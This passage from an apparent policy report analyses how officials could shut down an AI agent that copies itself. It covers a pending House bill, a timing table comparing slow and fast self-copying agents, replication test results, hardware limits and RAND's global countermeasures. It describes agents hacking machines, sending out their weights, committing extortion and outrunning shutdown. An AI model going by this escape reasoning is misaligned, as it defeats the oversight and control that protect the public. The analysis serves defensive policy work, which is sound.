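At the end of November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the end of the current Congress on January 3, 2027. That leaves little time for both chambers to approve the bill and the president to sign it. The most likely way to meet the deadline would be to attach it to a larger bill that has to pass.

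Congress has shown little hurry so far, and the Hugging Face breach evidently did not change that. When reporters asked in September about the AI bills then before the Senate, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, replied that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

If the bill passes in December, the secretary could issue emergency orders at once, using the definitions in the text, but the rules on shutdown capability would not be due until about the end of March. If it does not pass, it expires with this Congress, and Lieu would have to reintroduce it. He would be in a stronger position by then, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on November 18 and will control the House from January. He is also drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing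 and disclosure.

A delay of a few months might improve the bill. Its sponsors could rewrite the exclusion for tests in light of what happened in July, count revenue by company instead of by model, and decide whether a data center should have to obey.

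## An AI that has copied itself: RAND's three global options

A shutdown order from a judge, a governor or the Homeland Security Secretary is useful only while the AI is still running on the machines it covers. Colgan and colleagues concede in their footnote on fast-copying agents that cutting power is unlikely to work if the agent has already re-established itself elsewhere.

Their caveat is that cutting the power can end the incident only if officials stop the machines before the agent has copied itself elsewhere. The agent has to find other machines, send its weights there and start a working copy. In that time, officials have to notice the agent, trace it to a building, get an order and carry out the shutdown. Colgan and colleagues mention only detection and the order, but the agent can also use the hours spent on tracing and disconnection.

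In the table, the same officials face two agents, each with a terabyte of weights to send. The slow agent must find a new supplier of computers, and its data center limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second. The fast agent already has an account with another cloud company and a 10-gigabit connection.

| Step | Slow agent | Fast agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find suitable machines | 10 days | 1 hour |
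| Send the weights | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| Start and check the copy | 1 day | 30 minutes |
| Agent's total | About 12 days | Under 2 hours |
| Officials notice the agent | 3 days | 3 days |
| Officials trace it, get an order and stop the machines | 22 hours | 22 hours |
| Officials' total | About 4 days | About 4 days |

The transfer times are simple arithmetic, and the officials' 22 hours is the quick estimate for a court order to the data center. The other figures are guesses. The guess of three days to notice is optimistic, since OpenAI's alert in July came eight days after the break-in began.

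Officials have about eight days to spare against the slow agent. They could lose that margin if they cut the grid supply instead of having the operator switch off the machines. They would still be ahead if the generators powered the whole building, because the diesel would last only two days. But if the operator reserved the fuel for one tenant, the generators could run for 19 days, and the agent would finish copying itself well before the fuel ran out.

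A quicker court would not help against the fast agent, because the agent would have left before anyone noticed it. OpenAI's new rule, which allows 30 minutes to raise an alert and 30 more to pause the activity, would be just fast enough to stop the agent. Only the company running an agent can act that quickly.

The officials' chances improve if the agent does not try to copy itself until it learns that a shutdown is coming. It then has only the time between that warning and the moment the machines stop or lose their network connection, which is another reason to unplug the cables first.

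### What tests have found about self-copying

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the weights, the application code and the software they need to run. As far as OpenAI has reported, its agents that attacked Hugging Face did not replicate by that definition, because the models stayed at the company.

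Early tests divided self-replication into parts. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, is a set of tasks built for the British government's AI Security Institute that covers skills such as obtaining computing power. The institute cautions that a model could pass every part and still be unable to replicate itself, though a model that fails some parts probably can't replicate. In results from the third quarter of 2025, the institute found that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

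Air, Volkov and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested the full process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told models to break into another computer and install a working AI model there. In runs where the model did not refuse, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded 6 percent of the time. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded 81 percent of the time. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4, which refused in more than half of its runs.

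The Claude and GPT models could not send their own weights, which stayed on their developers' servers, so they installed a copy of Qwen, an openly downloadable model. The Qwen models copied themselves. One spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after a single initial instruction.

If every copy made another at that pace, one copy would become almost 17 million in 22 hours. That number is unrealistic because there are not millions of suitable, unprotected AI servers, so a shortage of machines would probably slow a spreading AI long before the copying time did.

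The test was easier than a real escape would be, because each target had one simple flaw, no other defenses and the right hardware already installed. In separate laboratory trials of a larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 percent for the first copy to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. The models were also following instructions, so the results measure their ability to copy themselves but don't show whether they would try without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure.

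Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies on it had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. It also covers only systems up to mid-2025, which predate the models that did best in Palisade's test. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions. Anyone planning a shutdown should probably give more weight to the Palisade result, while keeping in mind how easy its targets were.

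AI companies have meanwhile given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic dropped it in 2026 from the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases. Both changes look premature given how fast the success rates rose.

### What still limits copying

Hardware is the firmest limit on where an AI can copy itself. The smallest model that copied itself in the Palisade test ran on a data center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a frontier model may need a whole rack of chips. Colgan and colleagues write that some agents seem able to transfer to "almost any device", which is too strong if they mean frontier models. The claim is true of the light software around a model, which can run on a laptop and send requests to a model elsewhere, but an agent of that kind stops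 working on every device once someone shuts down the model.

A lack of money would hold back many agents, but probably not the one committing extortion. Renting a rack of 72 chips at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost about $5,200 a day, which a few false consulting fees would cover. Cloud companies ask new customers for payment details and sometimes for proof of identity, but the agent could avoid much of this checking by using the firm's verified account.

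The need for access to the weights is a strong protection when a developer keeps a closed model on its own servers. In the extortion example, the private license puts the weights on the firm's leased machines, where the agent may be able to reach them. This arrangement also prevents the developer from shutting down the agent. Limiting outgoing traffic would be a cheap way to slow copying. At 100 megabits a second, sending a terabyte takes about 22 hours, about the time the quick court order takes from complaint to shutdown.

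These limits apply mainly to running a copy. Storing one takes only disk space, at perhaps a few tens of dollars a month per terabyte. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI could leave dormant copies that start again after the authorities relax their restrictions, so stopping every running copy might not be enough.

### Vermeer's assumptions

If officials act too late, they may face copies of the AI running in dozens of countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do then. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, considers a far more serious threat than a few hundred cases of extortion. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that it poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to human well-being and the continuity of the US government.

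The study considers three measures that might work globally and that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice. It leaves out power cuts to data centers because they are too local. Vermeer told Vox that in discussions of such scenarios "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". The study sets out what would have to be true for each of the three measures to work.

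### High-altitude electromagnetic pulse

The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground to wreck the computers the AI runs on. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that causes sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna, which might destroy small components connected to the antenna.

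Nobody knows how well this would work, and the only real test would be to set off a pulse. A windowless building with metal siding, like many data centers, would reduce the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside. Each pulse would be close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

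Long wires pick up more of the pulse's energy than short ones, so it might damage the power grid more than the computers. It could cause a power cut across a continent while some data centers kept running on their own generators. People would lose the electricity and communications they needed to live and to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers, seeing American warheads explode over their territory, might reasonably conclude that a nuclear war had begun and fire back.

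Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the necessary conditions would hold, especially for a worldwide pulse, and concludes that the option may not be viable. If officials can identify specific targets, Vermeer would rather they cut power to a cluster of data centers or a region. That is surely better, but events in Northern Virginia suggest that it would often fail too, because the data centers would switch to backup power.

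### A global internet shutdown

Shutting down the internet would leave the copies running but make it harder for them to spread and coordinate. Vermeer examines three ways to do it.

Large networks constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the biggest providers withdrew that information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of those providers are outside the United States, and automatic systems would probably detect the change and try to reverse it. The AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

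Officials could instead disable the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run the servers, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this may be the more manageable approach. But other computers keep copies of the address records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. The fast agent needs less than two hours to copy itself, and it could do without the system by using numerical addresses directly.

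The third way is to disconnect cables. More than 1,000 exchange points connect networks around the world, and companies have laid or planned over 600 undersea cables. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Loudoun County alone carried an estimated 50 to 70 percent of internet traffic in 2016. But private links and satellites would remain. A more complete disconnection would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites, which Vermeer judges infeasible without rebuilding parts of the internet to allow it.

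Shutting down the internet would cause harm at once, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the control systems of factories and utilities all use it. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to coordinate the work, which may be the strongest argument against the plan.

### AI tools against the rogue AI

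The last option is to use other programs against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A hunter/killer AI would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them.

Both would have to break into computers and stay there, as the rogue AI does. The vermin would need to adapt quickly enough to survive the rogue AI's countermeasures, and could slow down computers that hospitals and other services depend on. An off switch would make the vermin easier to remove afterward, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

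The hunter AI would have one advantage, because governments could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI would have to find machines where it could. But the hunter might need nearly as much freedom as the rogue AI, and people could then lose control of it too. Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, would use them mainly to remove an AI that other measures had already contained, because the tools cannot immediately cut off its power or network connection.

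Vermeer suggests combining the measures, for example by using a hunter to remove copies and an internet shutdown to slow those that remain, but warns that even this might not be enough.

### Extremely costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher's framework helps show where cutting power fits among these measures. If regaining control is extremely costly, people need a plan to contain the AI and then remove it. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, and the only worthwhile work is to prevent the situation in the first place. One of Gruetzemacher's examples of prevention is a physical shutdown for all large-scale power generation and distribution that no one could override by hacking. That would keep people in control of the grid, but it might not cover a data center's own diesel generators.

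Gruetzemacher also distinguishes four situations in which an AI works against human control, based on how capable the AI is and how widely it has established itself. The last column shows what cutting power to one building would do in each situation.

| Situation | Description | Use of a local power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance rogue | Resists shutdown but lacks the ability or access to be hard to contain | Seldom needed |
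| Self-exfiltration window | Capable and newly independent, but still dependent on identifiable machines | Possibly decisive |
| Swarm | Many modestly capable copies on cloud and consumer devices | Stops a few copies |
| Entrenched rogue AI | Capable, widespread and ready for countermeasures | Very little |

The extorting agent counts as recoverable under Gruetzemacher's main division, because people could regain control by stopping one tenant's machines and closing its accounts. "Extremely costly" may even overstate how hard that would be. The agent falls between the first two rows of the table because it is harder to contain than a nuisance but less capable than the system Gruetzemacher has in mind for the self-exfiltration window. That window is also meant to be brief, whereas the extorting agent operates for several weeks.

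Gruetzemacher puts measures confined to one data center in the mildest class of responses, since the middle one covers whole clusters or cloud regions. Gruetzemacher suggests moving to a harsher class when the incident has done roughly as much damage as the harsher measures would. That test would allow cutting power to a single building fairly early, since a few days' lost business for the other tenants would probably cost less than break-ins at hundreds of organizations.

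### Where a local power cut fits

Cutting power to one building is useful only after people can no longer stop the AI in software and before it has a working copy elsewhere. That period lasts less than two hours with the fast agent, so officials who need four days will miss it. With the slow agent, it lasts up to 12 days, long enough for a power cut to matter if nobody can reach the data center operator and the backup power is weak.

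Neither paper covers the harder case of an AI that has made only a few copies. Colgan and colleagues exclude agents that copy themselves quickly, while Vermeer excludes local measures. Gruetzemacher doubts this stage would last, because an AI that has spread beyond one data center has probably spread much further.

If officials nevertheless found five copies in three countries, they would have to stop all five in less time than a remaining copy takes to make a replacement. Disconnecting the buildings one by one over a week would achieve little against the fast agent, although it might slow the AI down if the remaining copies ran on poorer hardware.

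Stopping all five within two hours would require preparation. Vermeer argues that if governments plan together before a crisis, they can rely on quick local, regional and national action instead of a desperate global measure by one country. To stop the chain of copies in the Palisade test, officials in Canada, the United States, Finland and India would have needed to know whom to call and to have domestic authority to act on one another's evidence within the hour.
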